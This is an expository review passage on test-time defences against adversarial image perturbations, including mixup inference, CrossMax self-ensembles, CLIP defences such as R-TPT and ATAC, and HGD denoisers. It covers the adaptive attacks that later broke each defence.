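*Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) constructs an example in which the best possible mixup classifier fails to minimise the ordinary training loss, so it does badly on unblended images. The paper also proves that mild conditions on the data prevent this. Global linearity is therefore a reasonable approximation for some datasets, but a defender has to check whether it holds for theirs.

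### Which images to mix in

The defence has three variants, which differ in how the defender chooses s. In each, the defender first classifies the submitted image without blending, which gives a predicted label that may be wrong.

Other-label mixing samples images from every class except the predicted one. Take ten classes, λ = 0.5 and a clean image that the network labels correctly. The submitted image contributes 0.5 to its true class. The sampled images share the other 0.5 equally among nine classes, which gives each of them 0.5/9, or about 0.056. The true class wins easily. In general it wins on a clean image if

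λ > (1 − λ)/9, which simplifies to λ > 1/10

With L classes the condition is λ > 1/L. At exactly 1/10, all ten classes tie.

Predicted-label mixing samples images from the predicted class instead. A correctly classified clean image then keeps its probability of 1, because both parts of the blend belong to the same class. The table extends the calculation to attacked images, using the same ideal model. "Destroyed" means G falls to zero in the blend, and "survives" means the submitted image still counts entirely towards the attacker's class.

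| Mixing and input | True class | Attacker's class | Each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-label, clean | 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Other-label, perturbation destroyed | 0.556 | 0 | 0.056 |
| Other-label, perturbation survives | 0.056 | 0.5 | 0.056 |
| Predicted-label, clean | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted-label, perturbation destroyed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Predicted-label, perturbation survives | 0 | 1 | 0 |

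Other-label mixing can recover the true class because the samples exclude the attacker's class and include the true one. In this model, the prediction is correct as long as less than about 56% of the perturbation's shift remains.

Predicted-label mixing cannot recover the correct class at λ = 0.5, because the sampled images belong to the attacker's class and the correct class can at best tie with it. It works better as a detector, since the probability of the predicted class stays at 1 for a clean image and falls to 0.5 when mixing destroys a perturbation.

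The combined variant first uses predicted-label mixing to detect adversarial images, then applies other-label mixing to the images it flags. The code released by Pang and colleagues sets λ to 0.5 for the detection step and 0.4 for the correction step, and uses a threshold of 0.2 to flag images.

### Results when the attacker ignores the mixing

Most of the original experiments used an attacker that Pang and colleagues called oblivious. Like Guo and colleagues' gray-box attacker, it had the network's weights but did not know about the defence, in this case the blending. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under 200 steps of untargeted PGD.

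| Training | Test-time defence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup | None | 3.1% |
| Mixup | Other-label mixing | 18.3% |
| Mixup | Random cropping | 28.3% |
| Mixup | Combined mixing | 30.7% |
| Interpolated adversarial | None | 42.5% |
| Interpolated adversarial | Other-label mixing | 63.3% |

On the mixup network, other-label mixing did ten points worse than random cropping, a defence that Athalye and colleagues had already reduced to 0% accuracy on ImageNet. The combined variant beat cropping by 2.4 points, but this lead could be due to chance. The example commands in the released code test such baselines on 1,000 images, and with that many images each figure has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

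Mixing therefore had little advantage over an older defence, even against an attacker who ignored the mixing. The last row looks much better. Its accuracy of 63.3% would have been far above what adversarial training achieved at the time, and the 20.8-point gain required no further training.

### The original adaptive attack

Pang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the mixing. This attacker sampled up to 30 images, computed a separate PGD perturbation for each, and averaged them. The interpolated network with other-label mixing still kept roughly 57% accuracy.

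Tramèr and colleagues re-tested mixup inference as one of their thirteen defences. They chose it partly because it blends images that lie far apart, whereas most random defences make a local change. They found the small drop from 63% to 57% suspicious, since an attacker who accounts for a defence should nearly always do much better than one who ignores it.

The paper also gave conflicting descriptions of the attack. The main text described averaging several finished adversarial examples, while the appendix described a single PGD run that estimated the gradient across several blends. Tramèr and colleagues read the source code and found that it used the first method.

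That method is weak for two reasons. Each perturbation comes from an attack that does not work well against the defence, and averaging poor perturbations is unlikely to produce a good one. Averaging can also make the perturbation smaller than the limit allows. Suppose the limit is 8 levels per pixel, and 18 of the 30 perturbations raise a pixel by 8 while 12 lower it by 8. Their average raises the pixel by (18 − 12) × 8/30 = 1.6 levels, a fifth of the limit. An attacker who averages the gradients and then takes the sign at every step can move the same pixel by all 8 levels.

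### The re-test

Tramèr and colleagues treated the blending as part of the network and ran PGD through the whole procedure. If z gives the network's logits, the defended output for K sampled images is

ẑ(x) = (1/K) · [z(λx + (1 − λ)s₁) + … + z(λx + (1 − λ)s_K)]

Every operation is differentiable, so the attacker does not need BPDA. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to x is λ times the average of the gradients at the K blends. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the factor λ does not affect the attacker's steps. Input transfer does not protect the image either, because the attacker fits the perturbation to the blends rather than to x₀ alone.

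They ran 50 steps of size 1/255. At every step they drew new images to mix in, as many as the defence uses for a prediction. By their description that number is 15 for other-label mixing, so the attack needs 750 gradients per image. They did not add EOT, which they said they had not needed. The defence already averages over its own random samples, which gives the attacker much of the benefit of EOT.

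The table compares the three attacks on other-label mixing. The last column subtracts the 42.5% that the interpolated network keeps without any mixing.

| Attack | Accuracy | Gain from mixing |
|---|---|---|
| PGD that ignores the mixing | 63.3% | 20.8 points |
| Averaged perturbations | about 57% | about 14.5 points |
| PGD through the mixing | 43.9% | 1.4 points |

Nearly all of the remaining accuracy comes from the adversarial training. The other 1.4 points are doubtful, because the 42.5% comes from a 200-step attack and the 43.9% from a 50-step one. Tramèr and colleagues expected more steps or repeated runs to lower the 43.9% further, but the blending made each run too slow for them to test this.

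Their description of the defence differs in places from the original, which averaged probabilities over 30 blends rather than logits over 15. Using more blends would probably not make the defence effective, since averaging over more of them makes the output less random and gives the attacker a steadier gradient.

On the advice of the defence's designers, Tramèr and colleagues ran this test only on other-label mixing with the interpolated network, so no comparable figures exist for predicted-label mixing, the combined variant or the network with mixup training alone. That last network kept 3.1% accuracy without mixing. If mixing adds as little there as it did on the interpolated network, the reported 18.3% and 30.7% would fall to a few per cent.

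The combined variant has two stages, but the attacker may need to defeat only one. If a perturbation survives predicted-label mixing, the detector does not flag the image and the wrong label stands. The detector makes this easier by blending in images of the attacker's class.

### A similar mistake with ME-Net

Tramèr and colleagues found a related fault in the evaluation of ME-Net, another randomised defence from 2019. ME-Net drops a large share of an image's pixels at random and estimates the missing values from the rest, much like Guo and colleagues' total variation minimisation. Its designers restarted their attack many times but did not average gradients over the random masks within each run, and restarting does not help if every run follows a noisy gradient.

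On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an attack that averaged over 40 masks per step reduced ME-Net's accuracy from 35% to 15% with standard training, and from 50% to 32% with adversarial training. The same architecture keeps over 40% with adversarial training and no ME-Net, so ME-Net made the adversarially trained network less robust. Mixup inference did not have this effect. One likely reason is that Lamb and colleagues' method attacks the network directly during training, while ME-Net's training used examples generated through the random masks with an attack that was too weak.

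### Replies and later work

Tramèr and colleagues contacted the teams behind all thirteen defences before publishing and offered to share their code or adversarial examples. Twelve teams replied and confirmed that the attacks worked. The paper does not name the other team.

Mixing remained popular as a training method. *A Survey of Mix-based Data Augmentation* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 70 ways of combining training examples and described mixup inference as the active use of mixup at test time.

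More recent test-time defences have kept the averaging but dropped the other images. In *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) shift the submitted image by small distances, compute the network's features for each shifted copy, realign the features and average them. The method needs no training, and because it blends in no other images, it avoids the loss of support for the true class that mixing causes. They report recovering up to 68.1% of the accuracy that image classifiers lost to attacks. For example, if an attack lowered accuracy from 90% to 20%, recovering that share of the loss would raise it to about 68%. But the procedure has a closed-form formula, so an attacker who knows it could try running PGD through the shifts and the average, an approach that worked against mixup inference.

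## Ensembles over resolutions and random views in newer models

Guo and colleagues averaged a network's predictions over 30 random crops, hoping that a perturbation would not fool it on most of them. A 2024 classifier that processes four resolutions of an image at once uses the same idea, as do 2025 defences for large models that match images with text. Both newer approaches had high reported accuracy under attack, but it fell sharply once researchers designed attacks specifically for them.

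### Four resolutions in one input

The defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) was inspired by the small involuntary eye movements that constantly shift the image on the retina. It makes four versions of a 32 × 32 image, with 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels per side. It shifts each version at random by up to 3 pixels, adds noise, slightly changes the contrast and colour, and scales all four back to the same size. Stacking the four three-channel versions gives a 12-channel input, which the network classifies in one pass.

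The defender can start from an existing network, replace its first and last layers to fit the new input and classes, and train it briefly at a low learning rate. Fort and Lakshminarayanan did this with a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, at first without adversarial training.

The second part of the defence trains a simple linear classifier on the output of each intermediate layer, so that each layer gives its own prediction. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked the final prediction on CIFAR-10, most earlier layers still predicted the original class. Attacks on early layers likewise had little effect on later ones. These results suggested combining the layers' predictions by vote, although attacks on single layers are weak evidence of whether a perturbation could fool many layers together.

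### The CrossMax vote

If the defender simply averages the logits, one badly fooled layer can decide the result. Fort and Lakshminarayanan designed a voting rule, CrossMax, to prevent this:

1. From each predictor's logits, subtract that predictor's highest logit.
2. From each class's resulting scores, subtract the highest score that any predictor gives the class.
3. For each class, take the median score across predictors, or the third-highest score if the predictors are layers of one network.
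4. Choose the class with the highest result.

In the invented example below, an attacker has made predictor C very confident that a cat is a car.

| | Cat | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits of A | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Logits of B | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Logits of C | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Plain average | 3 | 1.67 | 4.67 |
| A after step 1 | 0 | −2 | −3 |
| B after step 1 | 0 | −3 | −4 |
| C after step 1 | −12 | −11 | 0 |
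| A after step 2 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| B after step 2 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| C after step 2 | −12 | −9 | 0 |
| CrossMax result (median) | 0 | −1 | −3 |

The plain average chooses "car" and CrossMax chooses "cat". A median of the original logits would also choose "cat" here, but the subtractions improved accuracy in experiments. With ten CIFAR-10 networks and an attack budget of 4/255, accuracy under attack was 4% with the median alone and 22% with the full rule. Swapping steps 1 and 2 of the full rule reduced accuracy to 0%.

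CrossMax also removes much of the gradient. In the example, the result for "cat" comes from a predictor that ranks "cat" first. That predictor's "cat" logit minus its highest logit is 0 for any nearby image, so the gradient is zero. The result for "car" depends only on A's logits, so its gradient doesn't show how to make B predict "car". If a different predictor supplies the median as the image changes, the gradient changes abruptly.

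### Two ways to count the survivors

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the defence at 8/255 with AutoAttack's mode for randomised classifiers, which had barely lowered the accuracy of the tuned version of BaRT. Their strongest model applies CrossMax again to the outputs of three separately trained networks. They reported about 72% accuracy for it on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. The best adversarially trained networks at the time scored 73.71% and 42.67%.

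The paper's results table also gives accuracy after each stage of AutoAttack. These figures are lower than the headline ones, which would be impossible for a deterministic classifier. They are probably lower because the stage figures count an image as an error once the network mislabels it during the attack, while the headline figures come from classifying the finished images again with fresh randomness.

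| Model | Clean | Classified again | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, four resolutions only | 89.17% | 41.44% | 21.88% |
| CIFAR-10, with layer voting | 87.14% | 53.12% | 43.75% |
| CIFAR-10, three voting networks | 90.20% | 71.88% | 68.75% |
| CIFAR-100, three voting networks | 67.71% | 48.16% | 37.32% |

As with BaRT, a single unlucky draw can distort either count, and the defence beat the CIFAR-100 record by 5 points on one count and fell 5 points short on the other. Light adversarial training raised the headline figures to 78.13% and 51.28%, well above both records, but the corresponding stage figures were 72.65% and 43.04%, roughly level with the records. The CIFAR-10 tests also used only 128 images, which gives a standard error of about 4 points.

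Fort and Lakshminarayanan had another reason to believe in the defence. When they let an attacker make large changes to an image, the result looked to a person like the target class. For instance, the attack turned a cloud into a snowy mountain. They hypothesised that a classifier whose adversarial examples make sense to people will also be robust.

### The re-test and its own mistake

In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues found that the randomness and the voting rule both obscured the gradient. The loss surface around test images was full of spikes, so the slope at one point poorly predicted the loss nearby. They also ran a unit test, which checks whether an attack can find an adversarial example known to exist. A sound attack should nearly always pass, but the standard attack passed only 60% of the time.

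Their adaptive attack used only existing techniques. It replaced CrossMax with a plain average, so that gradients reached every layer, and transferred the resulting perturbations to the real defence. It also used EOT to handle the random shifts and noise, ran more steps, and switched to a hinge loss, which directly compares the scores of the true class and the highest-scoring wrong class. At 8/255, the attack reduced accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. Human-looking adversarial examples were therefore not a reliable sign of robustness.

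Those figures come from a corrected version published in February 2025. The first version, from November 2024, reported accuracy close to zero because of a bug. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and the bug limited each round's changes to within 8/255 of the previous round's output instead of the original image. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, measured a total change of 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three. Over 20 rounds, the total could reach 160/255. The re-test's first author confirmed the error in December 2024.

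Fort also objected that the re-test had attacked a weaker demonstration model. When he ran a properly limited attack on a ResNet-152 that took a vote among all 54 layers, he measured a preliminary accuracy of just over 20% on CIFAR-100. This is better than the re-test's 14%, but less than half the 48% originally reported and well below what adversarial training achieved.

His other objection is to the perturbation budget. He showed a lecture audience two images that had fooled the model and gave them a short list of classes to choose from. Most people made the same mistakes as the model, taking a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. If a change within 8/255 alters what people see, a classifier that changes its answer accordingly should not be marked wrong. However, two small images and a restricted choice of answers cannot show how often this happens.

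### Random views for CLIP

CLIP is a model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. It converts an image or a piece of text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. To classify an image, the user writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP selects the prompt whose embedding is closest in direction to the image's embedding. It can therefore sort images into classes it was not specifically trained to recognise.

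CLIP has almost no adversarial robustness by default, and adversarial training at this scale takes a lot of compute and can damage the model's general ability. *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) compared several versions of CLIP on 13 datasets with a perturbation budget of 4/255. One adversarially fine-tuned version, TeCoA, raised average robust accuracy from 0.11% to 8.54% but lowered clean accuracy from 62.57% to 35.63%. Many researchers have therefore tried to defend CLIP at test time without changing its weights.

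R-TPT, a defence by Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *R-TPT*, works on 64 randomly altered views of each image. The defender:

1. selects the views on which CLIP's prediction is most confident;
2. adjusts the embedding of the words "a photo of a" with one gradient step, to make those predictions more confident;
3. averages the predictions over all views, with less weight on outliers.

The second step modifies an earlier method that minimised the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the average prediction p̄. For the predictions p₁, …, p_B on the selected views, that entropy splits into two parts:

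H(p̄) = (1/B) · Σ_b [ H(p_b) + KL(p_b ‖ p̄) ]

The first part is the uncertainty of each view's prediction. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far each prediction is from the average. Minimising this divergence pulls the views into agreement, which is harmful if the attacked original image has distorted the average. R-TPT therefore keeps only the first part.

In the third step, the defender bases each view's weight on the average similarity between its embedding and those of its nearest neighbours. An attacked image's embedding tends to lie apart from those of its altered copies, so the image's weight is almost zero.

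On eight datasets at 4/255, Sheng and colleagues reported these average accuracies for a version of CLIP called ViT-B/16:

| Defence | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 3.0% |
| Plain average over views | 58.4% | 33.7% |
| R-TPT | 61.1% | 41.2% |

The 3.0% for undefended CLIP comes entirely from a dataset of aircraft, where every method has exactly the same accuracy with and without the attack. This looks like an error, since Su and Balogh measured 0% for undefended CLIP on that dataset. Without the aircraft dataset, the last column changes to 0%, 35.2% and 43.7%.

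Most of the protection comes from averaging. In a separate experiment with a ResNet-50 version of CLIP at 1/255, plain averaging raised robust accuracy from 2.4% to 41.3%, and the complete method reached 45.8%. Adjusting the prompt without averaging gave 3.6%.

Sheng and colleagues computed every perturbation on unprotected CLIP, so the attacker could not optimise through the defence. They argued that real attackers can download the open model but do not know what a deployer has added to it. Their attack is oblivious, but *Beyond False Stability* (2026) calls the same procedure the "standard white-box" setting for test-time defences, while stating that the attacker is unaware of the defence.

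### A perturbation that gives away the answer

ATAC, the defence by Su and Balogh, uses just five views: a mirror image and rotations of 15 and 30 degrees each way. For an image with embedding f and views with embeddings f₁, …, f₅, the defender computes the drifts

dᵢ = fᵢ − f

and their average d̄. On a clean image the drifts tend to point in different directions. On an attacked image they tend to agree, because each alteration weakens the perturbation and moves the embedding back towards the true class. The defender measures the agreement as the average cosine similarity between each drift and d̄. If it exceeds 0.85, the defender replaces f with f + 7d̄, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. (The published formula has the drifts the other way round, which would push the embedding away from the views and defeat the purpose.)

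The factor of 7 moves the embedding much further than averaging does. Suppose an attacked image of a cat has a similarity of 0.10 to the "cat" prompt and 0.30 to "car", and its views average 0.16 and 0.27 for the same prompts. Averaging the views would still give "car". ATAC multiplies the drift by 7, which gives 0.10 + 7 × 0.06 = 0.52 for "cat" and 0.30 − 7 × 0.03 = 0.09 for "car". Rescaling the embedding afterwards does not change the order.

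On images perturbed by ten steps of PGD against unprotected CLIP at 4/255, ATAC averaged 80.94% accuracy across the 13 datasets, compared with 33.05% for R-TPT and 8.63% for a plain average over nine flipped and cropped views. ATAC's accuracy on clean images was lower, at 60.20%. On Country211, where the task is to name the country a photograph was taken in, it scored 16.45% on clean images and 65.55% on attacked ones.

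True robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker is always free to submit the image unchanged. Su and Balogh investigated and found that the attack was leaking the answer. Untargeted PGD uses the true label to push the embedding directly away from the true class, so a defender who can estimate the direction of the push can reverse it. They tested this on six datasets by varying how much the attack relied on the true label:

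| Attack on unprotected CLIP | ATAC's accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD at 127.5/255 | 88.74% |
| PGD at 4/255 | 81.36% |
| PGD, stopped at the first error | 54.13% |
| PGD that only moves the embedding, without using a label | 37.51% |
| PGD towards a chosen wrong class | 35.44% |

Athalye and colleagues list accuracy that rises with the perturbation budget as a warning sign. An attack with a budget of 127.5/255 can turn nearly any image uniformly grey.

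### Optimising through the CLIP defences

Su and Balogh also built two attacks with full access to ATAC. One, called Avoid, tries to keep the drifts from agreeing so the correction never starts. The other, Lure, triggers the correction and uses EOT to find a perturbation that still gives the wrong label afterwards. On six datasets at 4/255, average accuracy fell from 76.67% under ordinary PGD to 24.25% under Avoid and 7.21% under Lure. The abstract calls the remaining accuracy "nontrivial robustness", but Lure needed only about 0.65 seconds per image.

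They ran similar tests on test-time counterattacks (TTC), a defence from *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025). TTC adds its own perturbation to move the image's embedding as far as possible from where the attacker left it, rather than averaging views. Its accuracy fell from 16.46% to 1.28%. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) reports that TTC also collapses under AutoAttack. The defence in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) also uses a counterattack, but guides it with randomly shifted, recoloured, blurred and noisy copies of the image.

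*You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect*, a 2026 conference paper, found the same problem in six recent test-time defences for CLIP, all of which failed under basic adaptive attacks. Each defence decided whether to change CLIP's prediction using a measurement that was supposed to differ between clean and attacked images, much as ATAC uses the agreement between drifts. The paper's own attack, CLIP-MAD, manipulates that measurement and markedly reduced the defences' accuracy across 13 datasets.

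R-TPT has also been tested against an attack that averages gradients over random views. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) compared it with a new multi-view defence, using EOT with four draws per step. R-TPT kept 45.80% accuracy on Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, and 12.77% on DTD, a dataset of textures. The new defence kept 73.14% and 28.72%, and the paper concludes that this advantage is not due to obfuscated gradients. Four draws are too few to support that conclusion, since even EOT with ten draws per step had greatly overstated the robustness of the tuned version of BaRT.

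## Denoisers trained on the classifier's own responses

Most of the transformations described so far, including cropping and blending, follow hand-written rules, but a defender can instead train a network to remove adversarial perturbations. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) did this for ImageNet in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, placing a denoiser in front of an unchanged classifier. They named the defence HGD because they trained the denoiser on the classifier's high-level responses to an image rather than on the image's pixels. HGD is deterministic, so an attacker has no randomness to average over. It won a large public contest in 2017, but in 2018 two teams reduced its accuracy to 0%.

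### Predicting the noise

The denoiser is a U-net, a network with two arms. The first arm shrinks the image in stages to pick up large structures, and the second enlarges the result again. Side connections carry fine detail from each stage of the first arm to the matching stage of the second. The output is an estimate of the adversarial noise, dx̂, which the defender subtracts from the attacked image x*:

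x̂ = x* − dx̂

An ordinary autoencoder has no skip connections, so it has to reconstruct the whole image from its narrowest layer. With one as the denoiser, the classifier labelled 58.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 75.3% with a U-net and 76.7% with no denoiser.

The obvious way to train a denoiser is to compare its output with the clean image x, pixel by pixel:

L = ‖x̂ − x‖₁

Pixel error is the sum of the absolute differences between the denoised and clean images. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, a U-net trained to minimise this error removed about 62% of it, but accuracy under attack was 13.8%, slightly below the undefended classifier's 14.4%. The autoencoder left more than twice as much pixel error as the U-net and still reached 36.7% accuracy, so pixel error was evidently a poor predictor of the classifier's accuracy.

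To find out why, Liao and colleagues measured how far each layer's response to a perturbed image xₚ was from its response to the clean one:

E_l = ‖f_l(xₚ) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖

Here f_l is the output of layer l. They averaged the error over 30 attacked images. After pixel denoising, the error started small but grew from layer to layer, which they called error amplification. At the top layer, it was close to the error for the untreated adversarial images, while random noise caused much less error.

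Pixel error does not always predict feature error. In a made-up example, a feature is the sum of two pixels, weighted by 10 and 0.1, and an attacker raises both pixels by 8 levels.

| | Error in pixel 1 | Error in pixel 2 | Total pixel error | Error in the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked image | 8 | 8 | 16 | 80.8 |
| Only pixel 2 corrected | 8 | 0 | 8 | 80 |
| Pixel 1 corrected, pixel 2 made worse | 0 | 28 | 28 | 2.8 |

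The pixel error falls by half in the second row with almost no benefit to the classifier, while in the third row most of the harm to the classifier disappears even though the pixel error nearly doubles.

### Comparing responses instead of pixels

HGD keeps the U-net and replaces the pixel loss with the difference between the classifier's responses to the denoised and clean images:

L = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖₁

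Liao and colleagues tried three versions:

- The feature-guided denoiser compares the outputs of the last convolutional layer, which hold more information than the class scores.
- The logit-guided denoiser compares the logits, which determine the predicted class directly.
- The class-label-guided denoiser uses the ordinary classification loss on the denoised image, and is the only one that needs the true labels.

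Training changes only the denoiser's weights, but the gradient has to pass back through the classifier to reach them, so both the denoiser and the classifier must be differentiable.

The logit-guided denoiser behaved like the third row of the example. Its output contained more pixel noise than the adversarial image it received. When Liao and colleagues plotted the noise this denoiser subtracted against the noise the attacker had added, the points were widely scattered and the fitted line had a slope above 1. The pixel denoiser's slope was below 1, meaning it removed only part of the perturbation. The team concluded that HGD partly cancels the attack and partly adds a helpful perturbation of its own, and called it an "anti-adversarial transformer".

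### Results against attacks on the bare classifier

To build the training set, they attacked each of 30,000 ImageNet images in seven ways, producing 210,000 adversarial images. The attacks took between one and eight gradient steps against three ordinary networks, separately or together, with budgets from 1/255 to 16/255. The team generated these images in advance, unlike in adversarial training.

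The table gives accuracy with Inception-v3 as the classifier. The attacks in the middle columns used Inception-v3, alone or with two other networks. Those in the last column used Inception-v4, which had no role in training.

| Defence | Clean | Attack using the classifier, 4/255 | Attack using the classifier, 16/255 | Transfer attack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 41.0% |
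| Pixel denoiser | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 55.7% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Feature-guided | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% | 71.8% |
| Logit-guided | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 72.2% |
| Class-label-guided | 74.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 71.1% |

The change of loss raised accuracy at 16/255 from 13.8% to 69.2%, while clean accuracy was half a point lower than the undefended classifier's. Denoisers trained this way also worked on classifiers and image classes not used in their training. One guided by Inception-v3 gave a ResNet 71.7% accuracy at the same budget, close to the 72.9% from a denoiser guided by the ResNet itself. Another, trained on 750 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, raised accuracy on the other 250 from 15.3% to 65.7%.

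However, the attacks were easy to defend against. Both attacks in the middle columns were among the seven used for training, though on different images. The class-label-guided denoiser did better on images attacked at 4/255 than on clean ones, even though true robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

Liao and colleagues called an attack white-box if it used the classifier that HGD protects. None of their attacks used the denoiser, and they concede in a footnote that these "white-box" attacks should be called oblivious under the definition in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. That paper also defines two better-informed attackers, neither of which was included in the original evaluation of HGD. The limited-knowledge attacker knows which defence is in place and how the defender trained it but doesn't have the trained parameters, and the perfect-knowledge attacker has those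 too.

The abstract nevertheless says that HGD makes a classifier more robust to white-box attacks, and readers have accepted this claim without question. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) repeats it seven years after the re-tests.

### The 2017 competition

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* describes a contest that Google Brain organised at the 2017 NIPS conference. Teams submitted programs, and the organisers ran every attack on 5,000 secret images and then every defence on the results. The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. Attacks could change each pixel value by at most 4, 8, 12 or 16 levels out of 255, with the limit chosen at random for each batch of 100 images. Attackers could not query the defences or see their weights.

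A defence earned a point for each attacked image that it labelled correctly. HGD came first with 95.3%. This is higher than Inception-v3's accuracy on clean ImageNet images, probably because the organisers took the labels for their new images from a trained classifier and then checked them by hand. That procedure favours images that are easy for networks to classify.

The winning entry averaged the logits of four classifiers, each with its own feature-guided denoiser. Two of the four classifiers had ensemble adversarial training, so the score does not isolate what denoising contributed. The entry was also the fastest of the top five, and the same team won both attack tracks.

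After the contest the organisers also calculated each defence's accuracy against the single attack that hurt it most.

| Defence | Place | Average accuracy | Accuracy against its worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HGD | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| Random resizing and padding | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Rafael Moraes | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Ensemble adversarial training (organisers' baseline) | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

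Based on the published scores, 145 attacks appear to have counted towards the average, so the winner lost less than 0.6 points by falling from 95% to 12% against one of them. A real attacker can choose which attack to use, so the last column is closer to a measure of security. The best defence by that measure finished 24th.

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, re-scored the winning entry under a stricter rule, which the following year's contest adopted. An image counted as correct only if the defence labelled it correctly under every attack. Against the five best attacks from 2017, with a perturbation budget of 32/255, the winner's accuracy was 0.04%, about 20 of the 50,000 validation images. Excluding the two attacks that reduced its accuracy most raised the figure to 13.4%. The budget was twice the contest's maximum and twice what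 HGD had trained on. But an adversarially trained ResNet-152, which had also trained at 16/255, had 43.1% accuracy against all five attacks.

### Running PGD through the denoiser

A denoiser followed by a classifier is just a longer network, so an attacker can run PGD through all of it, as with mixup inference. HGD does not obfuscate its gradients, so the attacker needs neither BPDA nor EOT.

Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, ran unmodified PGD through the denoiser and classifier, using the code and trained weights that Liao and colleagues had released. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, accuracy fell to 0%, and every targeted attack produced the label the attacker had chosen. The logit-guided denoiser's reported accuracy at that budget was 75.2%.

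Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues had already reached the same conclusion in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), with a perturbation limit half as large, 2/255. In their replication, HGD's accuracy barely fell, to 75%, when the attacker used only the undefended classifier, but it fell to 0% when PGD ran through the denoiser as well. They also cited a 2014 experiment on handwritten digits by Gu and Rigazio, in which an autoencoder stopped attacks made without knowledge of it but made the combined network easier to fool for an attacker who knew about it.

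Uesato and colleagues called such a gap the model's obscurity to an attack. It is the loss under the worst permitted perturbation minus the loss under the perturbation that the attack finds. The worst perturbation is unknown, but any stronger attack gives a lower bound on the obscurity. They measured it for five defences.

| Defence | Dataset and budget | Accuracy under the weaker attack | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
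|---|---|---|---|
| HGD | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | about 1% |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | about 10% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | no lower |

The evaluation used an attack called SPSA on JPEG compression and PixelDefend because they give no usable gradient. SPSA shifts every pixel up or down at random, then shifts each one the opposite way, and compares the two losses to estimate a direction. For random resizing and padding, the evaluation averaged over the defence's random draws. HGD had the largest gap of the five defences, even though the standard attack was enough to break it.

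They also tried SPSA on the adversarially trained network, in case its gradients were masked. Accuracy under SPSA was 51%, higher than under PGD, and only 0.2% of images were misclassified under SPSA but not under PGD. The difference between adversarial training and HGD is therefore unlikely to be due to PGD being a poor attack on the adversarially trained network.

Part of the explanation is that HGD's denoiser learned to undo perturbations fitted to undefended networks, and its training did not penalise it for being easy to fool itself. Liao and colleagues suggested using another network to generate the attacks during training, but left this to future work.

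### Pixel Deflection

Athalye and Carlini's note covers a second defence from the same 2018 computer vision conference. Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, combined random pixel changes with a conventional denoiser that needs no training. They reasoned that attackers spread perturbations across the whole picture but classifiers rely mainly on the object, so a defender can damage the background with little effect on classification.

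The defender first estimates where the object is. For each of the five most likely classes, a map shows which regions of the image support that class. The defender adds the maps together, halving the weight from one class to the next, and scales the sum so that its highest value is 1. Using five classes helps because an attack usually changes the top class but leaves the other likely classes in place. The defender then:

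1. picks a pixel at random;
2. reads its value m on the map and, with probability 1 − m, replaces the pixel with a random one from a small window around it;
3. repeats this 100 times;
4. smooths the image with wavelet denoising.

Once picked, a background pixel with m = 0.1 has a 90% chance of being replaced, and a pixel on the object with m = 0.9 has a 10% chance.

A wavelet transform rewrites the image as a sum of patterns of different sizes and orientations, each with a coefficient c. The denoiser moves every coefficient towards zero by a threshold T:

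c → sign(c) · max(0, |c| − T), with T = σ²/σₓ

With a threshold of T = 0.05, a coefficient of 0.30 becomes 0.25 and one of 0.03 becomes 0. The assumed noise level σ is 0.04, and σₓ measures how much the coefficients vary within one group of patterns. The threshold is 0.008 when σₓ is 0.2 and rises to 0.08 when σₓ is 0.02, so groups with little real detail lose the most.

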